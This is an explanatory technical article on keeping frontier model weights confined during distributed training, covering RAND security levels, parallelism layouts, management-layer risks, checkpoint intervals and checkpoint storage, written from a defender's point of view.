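# Keeping Frontier Model Weights Confined During Distributed Training and Checkpointing

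## What are model weights and checkpoints, and what does it mean to confine them?

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, has hundreds of billions of them or more. They are stored in large tables, called matrices, and the model computes its output by multiplying the input through them. The program that does this is short and fairly standard. Almost everything that separates a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its day) from an untrained one is in the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer.

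Developers that don't publish their model weights have to keep them secret. Confinement is the part of that job that concerns location: how many copies exist, which machines can read them, and how much data can leave those machines.

### Training steps, optimizer state and checkpoints

Training starts from roughly random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program measures how wrong the predictions were. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the next step begins from the new weights. A large run repeats this many times over weeks or months.

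Most optimizers use more than the latest gradient. Adam, the best-known family, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to determine how far to move the weight. A weight whose gradient has consistently pointed one way moves further than one whose gradient keeps changing sign. These running averages are part of the optimizer state. A training run that restarts without them may train less well until it has rebuilt them, but someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need them.

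The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs that do many multiplications in parallel. A frontier run uses thousands of them at once. During training, the weights and optimizer state are held in the accelerators' working memory, which loses its contents when a program crashes or a machine fails. Developers therefore periodically save the state of the run to storage that survives such failures. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, usually contains both weights and optimizer state, and training can restart from it. For security purposes, a checkpoint is also a complete copy of the model at the time it was saved.

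### Why a thief needs little besides the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, explains why weights deserve protection ahead of a developer's other secrets. Weights are the product of the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are second-hand estimates from 2023 and 2024, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion that running a finished model costs very little compared with training it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the report's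 lead author estimated that a thief would save hundreds of millions of dollars or more, since the published training costs leave out staff and infrastructure.

A thief with the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the tables. Neither is much of an obstacle. An engineer can memorize the architecture, many employees have to know it, and RAND thought that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Computing power is a somewhat better barrier, since amateurs can't run a very large model on a home computer, but a company or a government can buy or rent suitable machines.

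A developer's safeguards do not prevent misuse of stolen weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do this for a copy on somebody else's hardware. It also cannot rely on the model's own refusals. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working on protection against states, pointed out that whoever has the weights can remove the safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A leak also cannot be undone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and referred to press accounts of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

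A developer's training methods are also valuable secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, compared stolen weights with stolen know-how about training methods. Stolen weights provide a working capability at once, while a training method is useful only when somebody with enough chips, data and skilled staff applies it. It can then improve every later model, so some methods may be worth more than any one model. Methods are also much harder to protect, because they sit in code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on.

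RAND's case for concentrating on weights is therefore partly that they are practical to defend. The files run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. Most people who work with a model need its answers but not access to the weights themselves. Training data, by contrast, often comes from public sources. Even with its weights well confined, a developer would still be exposed to theft of its methods and to distillation, in which an outsider trains an imitation using only the model's answers.

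### RAND's five security levels

Most of this discussion uses the SL1 to SL5 scale from the same 2024 report. RAND defined each level by the attackers a system at that level should withstand, and described those attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attackers the system should resist | Rough size of a single operation |
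|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but access already in hand |
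| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built up over decades |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has everything that SL1 to SL3 require. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level covers, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND thought that the top cyber powers could each mount more than 100 operations a year of the SL4 kind, but only a handful of the SL5 kind.

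The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Broadly, the team assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were rated probably infeasible for everyone up to the SL3 class but feasible for states, so defences good enough against criminals may leave whole routes open to an intelligence agency.

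The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND suspected its ratings tended to be too low, since most advanced attacks never become public and a state can reuse tools it has already paid for. The levels are best read as a shared vocabulary for stating how much protection a system is meant to give, and the upper two are much less certain than the lower ones.

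RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It held that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies do not publish their security levels, but Thiergart's impression in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

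Her group, the SL5 Task Force, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Its main scenario is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the weights most worth stealing could well belong to a model it has not released to customers.

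### What it means to confine weights

To confine model weights, a developer keeps few copies of them, lets few machines read them, and gives those machines only one outbound path, which is too slow to transfer the whole model in any useful time.

Confining weights starts with limiting the number of copies. RAND put centralising the weights on a limited number of monitored systems at SL2, its second-lowest security level, and called it a prerequisite for many other controls. It listed extra, less secure copies among 38 routes to theft, because a thief can take a forgotten copy from a test server however well the company guards the main store. Once copies are limited, restricting which machines can read the weights and what software those machines may run leaves fewer places to attack and monitor.

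The narrow path relies on the model's size. Companies seldom disclose how large their best models are, but the estimates RAND relied on put GPT-4's weights in the terabytes. All calculations from here on assume a model with one trillion weights. At 2 bytes (16 bits) per weight, a common format for running a model, the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). A full checkpoint is larger because training commonly keeps a more precise 4-byte version of each weight, along with Adam's two running averages at 4 bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB in all. Two thirds of that is optimizer state (the running averages), which a thief can discard.

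Copying the 2 TB of weights out would take under three minutes over a 100 gigabit-per-second link, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, but about 185 days over a path limited to 1 megabit per second. The slower path could still carry some 20,000 words of plain text every second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but not for a public service with millions of users. RAND noted that models still perform decently with each weight cut to 4 bits, so a thief might settle for a 0.5 TB copy, which would take about 46 days. The limit therefore has to be based on the smallest copy worth stealing, and somebody has to notice the leak before the copy finishes.

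Thiergart and colleagues build their draft standard on this arrangement. Systems with direct access to protected weights sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated subnetwork inside a single facility, with a physical limit on outbound bandwidth that is meant to hold even if the other defences fail. RAND includes hardware limits on output from SL4 upward, although its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and how much they hinder legitimate users.

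All this suits a finished model in storage, whose weights no longer change and can stay encrypted on a few machines until someone needs them. During training, the weights change at every step across thousands of accelerators that must constantly exchange data at very high speed. The developer also has to save the weights repeatedly in case an accelerator fails.

Training creates copies of the weights in four places. The cluster's accelerators hold the weights in pieces, often several times over. Checkpoints repeatedly add full copies to storage during the run. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, requires updated weights on the separate machines that produce those attempts. Weight data also stays behind by accident in crash reports, on local disks or in memory that nobody cleared.

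## Why does one training run hold its weights on thousands of machines?

A large training run needs many accelerators because one cannot hold the model, and a group just large enough to hold it would take far too long to train it. Developers add more accelerators to finish sooner, and most of these hold copies of weights that other accelerators already have.

### How much memory a model needs during training

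Most large runs use mixed precision. The accelerators compute with a 2-byte working copy of each weight because that is faster, while the optimizer updates a more precise 4-byte main copy. The main copy and Adam's running averages make up the 12 TB of a full checkpoint, and the working copy raises the example model's total to 14 TB, or 14 bytes per weight. About 73 accelerators with 192 GB of memory each could hold that much.

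Gradients add to the total. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper whose method most training software now uses in some form, counts 2 bytes per weight for them, or 16 TB. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the chipmaker's open-source training library, counts 4 bytes. It also counts activations, the intermediate results that the model produces while reading a text (the forward pass) and that the program needs again to compute gradients as it works back through the layers (the backward pass). For Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, NVIDIA counts 0.8 TB of working weights, 4.9 TB of main weights and running averages, 1.6 TB of gradients and 5.6 TB of activations, or 12.9 TB in all.

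Muon, a newer optimizer, needs less memory than Adam. It updates a whole matrix of weights as one unit, while Adam adjusts each weight separately. *SS-HSDP* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Muon keeps one running average per weight instead of two. At the same precision, that would reduce the example model to 10 TB in memory, or about 53 accelerators, and each full checkpoint to 8 TB. Developers can save as much memory with Adam by storing its averages in 2 bytes each, which NVIDIA says has a negligible effect on training. Neither change shrinks the 2 TB of weights that a thief wants. Computing with 1-byte weights, as NVIDIA's fastest configurations now do, would shrink the example model's working copy to 1 TB.

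Memory therefore accounts for around a hundred accelerators, or a few hundred once activations are included, and the rest are there for speed. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated in 2019 that 1,024 GPUs of the time could hold a trillion-weight model, but they expected that training it could take over a year. In *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (2025), an expired draft for the internet's main standards body, Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues reported that Llama 3 405B was trained on 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs. NVIDIA calculated that 161 GPUs with 80 GB each would have had enough memory.

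### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. At each step they average their gradients, so the copies stay identical. This is the usual way to speed up a run with more hardware, and it is why a run holds many copies of the weights. The other three methods divide a single copy among the members of a group.

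Tensor parallelism splits every matrix in a layer across several accelerators. Each one multiplies with its slice and then combines its partial result with the others', several times per layer. Fressancourt and colleagues estimate that the method tolerates network delays of only tens of microseconds, so accelerators that share a matrix usually sit in the same server or rack.

Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a few complete, consecutive layers. After processing a batch, the accelerator passes the activations to the one with the next layers. This moves much less data and tolerates delays of tens of milliseconds, so it is the usual choice between racks.

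Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a set of small networks called experts replaces part of each layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, an openly published model, has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Each accelerator holds some of the experts in full. Tokens travel to the accelerators that hold their chosen experts, and the results travel back.

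Large runs combine these methods. NVIDIA advises developers to keep tensor and expert parallelism among accelerators that share its fastest links, use pipeline parallelism to spread the model beyond that group, and use any remaining hardware for data parallelism.

### What sharded optimizers change

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every copy of the model stores identical main weights and running averages. If N accelerators each hold a full copy at 16 bytes per weight, together they use 16N bytes per weight. ZeRO, the method from Rajbhandari and colleagues' paper, removes the duplicates in three stages.

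- In stage 1, each accelerator keeps only 1/N of the main weights and running averages and updates only that share. It now needs 4 + 12/N bytes per weight.
- Stage 2 also divides the gradients, which leaves 2 + 14/N bytes.
- Stage 3 divides the working weights as well, which leaves 16/N bytes.

With 64 accelerators, the cost per weight falls from 16 bytes to 4.2, then 2.2, then 0.25.

In the first two stages, every accelerator keeps a whole working copy of the weights in its memory. In stage 3, which the PyTorch library calls fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each accelerator permanently holds only a fragment, but it needs a layer's complete weights to compute that layer. *Chopper* (2025), a study of wasted GPU time in training, describes the resulting cycle. Before each layer, the accelerators collect that layer's fragments from one another. They compute, delete the collected weights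 and move on to the next layer. They collect the fragments again for the backward pass, then add up their gradients and split the sum among themselves so that each can update its own fragment. During one cycle, every accelerator receives every weight that its group shares, although it never holds them all at once.

Newer systems limit how far the weights travel. In hybrid sharding, which Xiang and colleagues also describe, the fragments are spread over a smaller group, and other groups hold duplicates. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a system for Huawei's Ascend chips, collects weights only within a tightly connected block of machines and sends gradients between blocks as one combined message per unit of the model. This creates more copies of the weights but reduces weight traffic on the wider network.

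Speed optimizations also affect where the weights are stored. NVIDIA's version of FSDP collects layers into two memory buffers that it keeps for the whole run, so a layer presumably stays in memory until a later one overwrites it. NVIDIA's library can also move the main weights and running averages into the server's ordinary memory while the accelerators compute, then bring them back for the update. This adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step. The most precise copy of the weights then spends most of the run in memory that the server's operating system manages.

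### How many copies published layouts hold

A single training run can hold dozens or hundreds of copies of a model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a 220-billion-weight model trained on 3,072 GPU tiles (separately usable parts of a GPU) of the Aurora supercomputer in the United States. Its developers split the experts 12 ways inside each server and the layers 8 ways across servers, so one copy took 96 tiles and the run held 32 copies. In the same project, a 20-billion-weight model fit inside a single server, so each of the 256 servers held a full copy.

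NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, by contrast, stores each expert only once. It has four pipeline stages of 64 GPUs, and within a stage each GPU holds four of every layer's 256 experts. The layers' other parts, such as attention (which relates each token to the others in the text), are copied on all 64 GPUs of a stage. NVIDIA's memory figures are consistent with this layout. Main weights and running averages take 32.1 GB per GPU, or 8.2 TB across the cluster, which is exactly one copy at 12 bytes per weight. Working weights and gradients take 9.3 TB, more than twice what one copy needs. On 1,024 older GPUs with less memory, NVIDIA used eight stages, which gives two copies of each expert and 64 copies of the attention weights.

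These are all benchmarks or short runs. The Aurora runs stopped at 100 billion tokens, and *Piper* (2026) measured speed, on models of up to 1.7 trillion weights and 1,024 GPUs. Frontier companies seldom publish their layouts. But if a developer trained the example model on 16,384 accelerators, with 512 to each copy as in NVIDIA's larger benchmark, the cluster would hold 32 copies of the experts, or about 64 TB of working weights, plus many more duplicates of the attention layers.

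### What travels during one training step

In the same DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, each step processes 8,192 texts of 4,096 tokens, or about 34 million tokens. At the speed NVIDIA reports for 256 of its GB200 GPUs, each step takes around 33 seconds.

Most of the traffic is activations. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and each needs one exchange to send tokens out and another to bring results back. That makes 116 exchanges in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass. NVIDIA uses 200 MB as a typical payload for one exchange. If that is the payload for one text, each text generates about 46 GB of traffic and a whole step about 380 TB, compared with 1.4 TB for a single copy of the model's working weights.

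When the backward pass is done, the copies of the model combine their gradients, and the optimizer updates the main weights. If ZeRO has divided the optimizer's work, each accelerator then sends its updated share of the weights to the others before the next step. Adam's running averages stay where they are. Muon needs complete matrices, so when a matrix is split between machines, one of them has to collect the pieces and send the results back. In Xiang and colleagues' design, the main weights and running averages still stay in place, and the machines exchange only temporary values computed from them.

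The table gives rough volumes for the example model, except in the first row.

| Traffic | When it moves | Rough volume |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Throughout the forward and backward passes | 380 TB per step in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark |
| Gradients | After the backward pass | 4 TB per copy of the model, at 4 bytes each |
| Updated weights (ZeRO stages 1 and 2) | Once per step | 2 TB per copy of the model |
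| Weights collected layer by layer (FSDP) | Twice per forward and backward pass | Up to 4 TB per accelerator, if one group divides the whole model |
| Temporary optimizer values (Muon) | Once per step | At most about 6 TB across the cluster |

Developers of very large models don't rely on FSDP alone because transferring 4 TB takes 80 seconds at 50 GB per second, NVIDIA's figure for a fast link between servers. When they combine FSDP with expert parallelism, each accelerator collects only the experts assigned to it.

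Only the two rows of weights give an eavesdropper the model directly. Gradients show how the weights are about to change, which is of little use alone. But someone with an old checkpoint and every later gradient could in principle apply the same updates and arrive at the current weights.

Very little of this data needs to leave the cluster. Each step reads 34 million tokens, or about 130 MB at 4 bytes per token, and the activations exchanged inside the cluster are nearly three million times larger. The cluster sends out progress measurements and logs, while checkpoints (12 TB each for the example model) go to storage that can be in the same building. Fressancourt and colleagues point out that training at a single site doesn't need to touch the internet. Training across several sites sends some of the internal traffic over long-distance links.

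### Why ordinary network controls fit badly inside the cluster

Security teams distinguish north-south traffic, which enters or leaves a data centre, from east-west traffic, which moves between machines inside it. Most controls were designed for north-south traffic. The usual defences inside the data centre are segmentation, which divides the network into zones and restricts traffic between them, and inline inspection, in which a device on the network path reads each message before forwarding it.

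*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used security standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, concluded that the standards lose much of their value in a training cluster. They assume the network has points where a control can inspect and block traffic, but the networks between accelerators have no such points.

Segmentation separates machines that have little reason to communicate, but the training methods require machines to exchange data in every step. In NVIDIA's benchmark with 1,024 GPUs, the 64 GPUs that share a layer's experts are spread across eight servers, so a firewall between those servers would have to let nearly all of their traffic through.

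Inspection also has to keep up with the speed of the traffic. The 380 TB in the GB200 benchmark works out to more than 11 TB per second across only 256 GPUs. NVIDIA found that expert traffic between servers takes 40 to 60 percent of training time before any optimization, and its engineers reorganized the whole computation to keep delays of a few milliseconds from slowing training. Training networks also use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system, so security software running on the server may not detect any of this traffic.

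Even an inspection device that was fast enough would have trouble deciding what to block. Under FSDP, normal training constantly sends complete layers of weights across the network. A message carrying weights to another accelerator in the same run looks the same whether or not someone has tampered with the receiving machine.

The foundation reviewed documents and says only that familiar monitoring techniques may be infeasible at these speeds. Monitoring traffic patterns might still work where reading the contents doesn't. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends detecting anomalies by monitoring how processes on different machines communicate. Training traffic is also unusually regular. Fressancourt and colleagues describe it as a few large flows that start at the same moment and then stop, so a machine that sends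 data between bursts, or to an unusual destination, might stand out. Neither draft reports testing this on a real cluster.

### Why the management layer can reach every shard

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access for outside users, and management. Administrators use the systems in the management zone to configure and repair everything else. Three of those systems have a path to every machine in a training run.

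The scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which job runs where and starts the training program on each server. The fabric manager configures the switches and routes of the training network. Each server's main circuit board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart or repair the server remotely even when its operating system has crashed. BMCs have their own network, and they can install firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and control how a server starts up.

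Operators can't remove these paths, because someone has to be able to replace, restart and update thousands of servers without walking up to each one. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failed server can halt a run that has been going for weeks.

The layout determines how much of the model an intruder gets from one server. In NVIDIA's 1,024-GPU benchmark, a server with eight GPUs holds one sixty-fourth of the expert weights and the attention weights for an eighth of the layers. For the example model, that would be roughly 31 GB of expert weights, and nobody could run those as a model. In the 256-GPU benchmark, each rack holds a quarter of the model. If a single FSDP group divides the whole model, every server in it receives all the weights during one step. On Aurora, each server already had the complete 20-billion-weight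 model.

A server's access to storage can matter more than the weights it holds in memory. NVIDIA's checkpoint software lets each accelerator read whichever parts of a saved model it needs, so a run can restart with a different layout. If an operator lets every server read the whole checkpoint because that is simplest, an attacker who compromises any one server can steal the model.

An intruder who controls the management layer can reach the weights however they are split across machines. One who controls the scheduler can run a program on every server in the job, with the same access to memory as the training program. One who controls the BMCs can change the software that loads before the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that such changes can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing a disk. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore calls the management layer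 a "blast radius multiplier" and recommends treating it as Tier-0, the label security teams use for systems that, if compromised, would give an attacker control of everything else. In practice, this means isolating management networks, hardening access to BMCs and vetting firmware suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson also want human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into production.

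Encrypting the links between accelerators would protect against someone tapping a cable or a switch, but it wouldn't stop an intruder in the management layer, who can reach the servers at either end, where the data is unencrypted. Stopping that intruder requires hardware that also shuts out the server's own administrators, which is the aim of confidential computing.

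## How often are checkpoints written, and how many copies do they make?

How often developers save a checkpoint depends mainly on how often something in the run fails and how long each save interrupts training.

### How often large runs fail

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning no accelerator can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so a single failure can halt the run. The training program then reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since.

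Meta published the best-known failure record in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, the training of Llama 3 405B stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for instance to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. About 78 percent of the unexpected stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and GPU faults alone accounted for 58.7 percent. Automated tools handled almost all of the unexpected stops, and the run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

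*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs of Meta's later hardware. At eight GPUs per server, that is roughly 40 percent below the Llama 3 rate. But the job was twice as large as Llama 3's, so it still stopped about every 2.6 hours.

For 100,000 GPUs, the same engineers report 18 minutes between failures. This number is less certain, because they call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and scaling up the failure rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give about 50 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for training clusters, cites an estimate between the two. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, link failures alone would probably stop a 100,000-GPU job in under half an hour.

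Smaller runs fail less often, though not in strict proportion to their size. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on training interruptions, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis by the infrastructure company Lablup, reports 56 hours between abnormal stops for a run on a 504-GPU cluster.

Engineers also interrupt runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 percent of training incidents on the company's platform over three months were restarts to change code or data.

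### How to choose the time between checkpoints

Saving more often takes more time from training but loses less work when something fails. A short calculation finds the best interval. Let δ be the time that training pauses for each save, T the time between saves, and M the average time between failures.

- Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run.
- A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work. This happens once every M, which makes the lost fraction T/(2M).

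The total loss is δ/T + T/(2M). A longer T shrinks the first term and increases the second, and the sum is smallest where the two changes cancel out, at δ/T² = 1/(2M). Solving for T gives the Young/Daly formula, **T = √(2δM)**. Each restart also takes time, but that time doesn't depend on T, so it doesn't affect the result.

With a 60-second pause and a failure every 3 hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval is √(2 × 60 × 10,800), or about 1,140 seconds (19 minutes). The run loses about 5 percent of its time to saving and another 5 percent to repeated work. Over 54 days it writes about 4,100 checkpoints, which at 12 TB each would fill 49 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes) if the developer kept them all.

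Lablup compared the formula with a real run, the training of a 102-billion-weight model on 60 servers. Its monitoring data showed 523 checkpoints in 55 days. Each was about 1.3 TB, close to the 12 bytes per weight assumed for the example model. Training paused for about 18 seconds per save, but this figure is rough because the monitoring system took a reading only every 30 seconds. The formula gave a recommended interval of 45 minutes between saves, but for most of the run the engineers saved every 2.2 hours.

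The longer interval added little lost time. By Lablup's calculation, they lost 2.2 percent of the run, compared with about 1.3 percent at the formula's best interval. Lost time rises slowly near the best interval, so doubling the interval raises it by only a quarter, and tripling it raises it by two thirds. A developer who wants fewer copies can therefore save somewhat less often than the formula recommends, but the extra time lost depends on how much is lost at the best interval. For the example model, doubling the interval to 38 minutes would raise lost time from 10.5 to about 13 percent, which is a lot of computing time on a frontier run.

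The formula also assumes that failures occur at random times. In Lablup's data, operators often stopped the run just after a checkpoint and lost only minutes of work, while some crashes destroyed two or three hours of it.

Other published intervals are close to the example's 19 minutes. Meta's 100,000-GPU design saves to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at roughly 20 seconds per step. Wan, Liu and colleagues give 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical.

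### Where a checkpoint goes

A checkpoint starts in accelerator memory and can pass through five more places. The first is host memory, the ordinary memory of the server that contains the accelerators. From there, copies may go to the memory of another server, called a peer, and to the server's own local disk. Next is a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage machines so that a whole cluster can read and write at once. Older checkpoints may move on to object storage, which is slower and cheaper and suits large files that people seldom open.

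Each storage location protects against more kinds of failure than the one before it. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into three classes. After a software crash, the server is still running and its host memory is intact. A hardware fault can wipe out one server's memory but not its peer's. A power cut can take down a whole rack, and if the peer is in the same rack, only remote storage is left.

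Meta's storage for Llama 3 held 240 PB on 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 TB per second, enough to write the example model's 12 TB in six seconds. Lablup's cluster sent its checkpoints over a dedicated storage network, physically separate from the training and management networks.

Writing 12 TB every 19 minutes averages 84 gigabits per second, which is 84,000 times what an outbound bandwidth cap of 1 megabit per second would allow. The main checkpoint store therefore has to be inside the protected area with the accelerators, and everything that reads from it has to either move inside too or use only the data that fits through the cap.

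### Saving without stopping

The simplest method pauses training until the whole checkpoint has reached storage. Asynchronous checkpointing pauses it only while each accelerator copies its shard into host memory, and a background process then sends the data to storage while the next steps run. *MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's account of training on more than 10,000 GPUs, reported that the copy into host memory takes several seconds.

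Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, shortened the pause further by using a fixed pool of host memory with two alternating buffers and by balancing the work so that no accelerator had much more to save than the others. When they trained a 405-billion-weight model on 8,960 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.59 seconds, and the complete checkpoint was in storage after 51 seconds. An earlier ByteDance setup took 200 seconds on average to save a 175-billion-weight model from 4,096 GPUs.

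Shorter pauses encourage developers to save more copies. With a pause of 0.6 seconds and a failure every 3 hours, the formula gives an interval of about 2 minutes between saves. For the example model, that would mean 41,000 checkpoints in 54 days, or nearly 500 PB. Storage space and bandwidth would limit checkpoint frequency long before the pause did.

Asynchronous saving leaves another copy in host memory. In the run that Lablup studied, each server set aside a buffer when training started and reused it for every save. The last checkpoint's data presumably stays there until the next save overwrites it.

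### Recovering from memory

A run can recover faster if it doesn't have to read from storage. *Gemini*, a research system that shares its name with Google's models, sent each server's shard to the memory of peer servers while training continued, according to *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (2023). Several groups have since built on the idea.

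Han and colleagues' TierCheck makes small, frequent saves of recent changes in local and peer memory, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage much less often. It deletes the copies in memory only once the matching full checkpoint is safely in storage. The tests covered 16 GPUs and models of up to 40 billion weights, so the measured speeds are weak evidence about frontier runs.

ByteDance has run a similar system, ByteRobust, in production. Wan and colleagues reported that it saves at every training step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. Each server keeps its own shard in host memory and on a solid-state disk, and a peer outside its working group holds a backup. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 percent of its time on productive training. One reason for this design was that remote storage can itself crash a run. The team had counted 1,104 errors from its distributed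 file system in three months.

The accelerators can also serve as the backup, since a large run already holds many copies of the model. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first models of that name, says that the usual periodic saves to storage would have wasted too much time at that scale. After a hardware failure, the run instead recovered from an intact copy of the model in memory.

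Salpekar and colleagues applied this idea to 100,000 GPUs. They divided the run into 10 to 20 complete replicas, and when a GPU fails, only its replica restarts while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after each failure from 10 minutes to 3. They calculated that this would raise the share of time spent on effective training from 44 to 80 percent.

The method moves a lot of weights across the ordinary server network. The healthy accelerators write their weights and optimizer state to host memory, and the restarting replica fetches them over HTTP to avoid using the fast training network. For the example model, each recovery would transfer about 12 TB. At one failure every 18 minutes, that is nearly 1 PB a day. A security team watching that network couldn't treat a large transfer of weights between servers as a sign of theft, because such transfers would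 happen 80 times a day.

But recovery from memory lets a developer write far fewer checkpoints to storage, because those checkpoints only have to cover the rare failures that destroy every copy in memory. If such a failure happened once every 10 days (an assumption, since Han and colleagues say only that rack failures are rare), saving every 3 hours would mean repeating about 0.6 percent of the run. The example model would then write 432 checkpoints in 54 days instead of 4,100.

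### How many checkpoints developers keep

A restart needs only the latest checkpoint, so a developer could delete each one soon after writing the next. Keeping all 4,100 from the example run would be expensive but possible, since they would take up a fifth of the storage Meta built for Llama 3.

The published evidence suggests that developers keep more checkpoints than they need for restarts. Lablup's run wrote about 680 TB of checkpoints over 55 days, while its storage filled by about 510 TB, mainly with checkpoints, which suggests it kept up to three quarters of them. ByteDance keeps every file so that engineers can trace problems later, and moves older ones from solid-state to hard disks under the same file names. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports saving 360 checkpoints of an openly published 65-billion-weight model. None of these runs was as large as the example model, and the cost of storage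 probably forces frontier developers to delete more checkpoints, but they seldom publish their rules for deleting them.

Engineers have good reason to keep old checkpoints, because some faults corrupt the weights without crashing anything and go unnoticed until the model performs worse in a test. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped to absurd values. An obvious remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault, if one still exists.

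### Who reads a checkpoint after it is written

Checkpoints have many uses besides restarting a job. In their ByteCheckpoint paper, Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform loaded a checkpoint into a different arrangement of accelerators from the one that saved it. Over six months, this happened 19,844 times for evaluation, 13,080 times to move a model to another stage of training, and 1,870 times to resume pre-training. The count includes image and video models and leaves out restarts on an unchanged arrangement, so restarts are probably more common than it suggests. Even so, many of the checkpoints were loaded by jobs other than the one that wrote them.

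- Evaluation jobs test the model's quality while training continues. They run on separate machines and usually download a new checkpoint soon after it appears.
- Fine-tuning starts from a finished pre-training checkpoint and produces more of them. Meta took Llama 3 through six rounds of it, and averaged several versions of the model at each stage.
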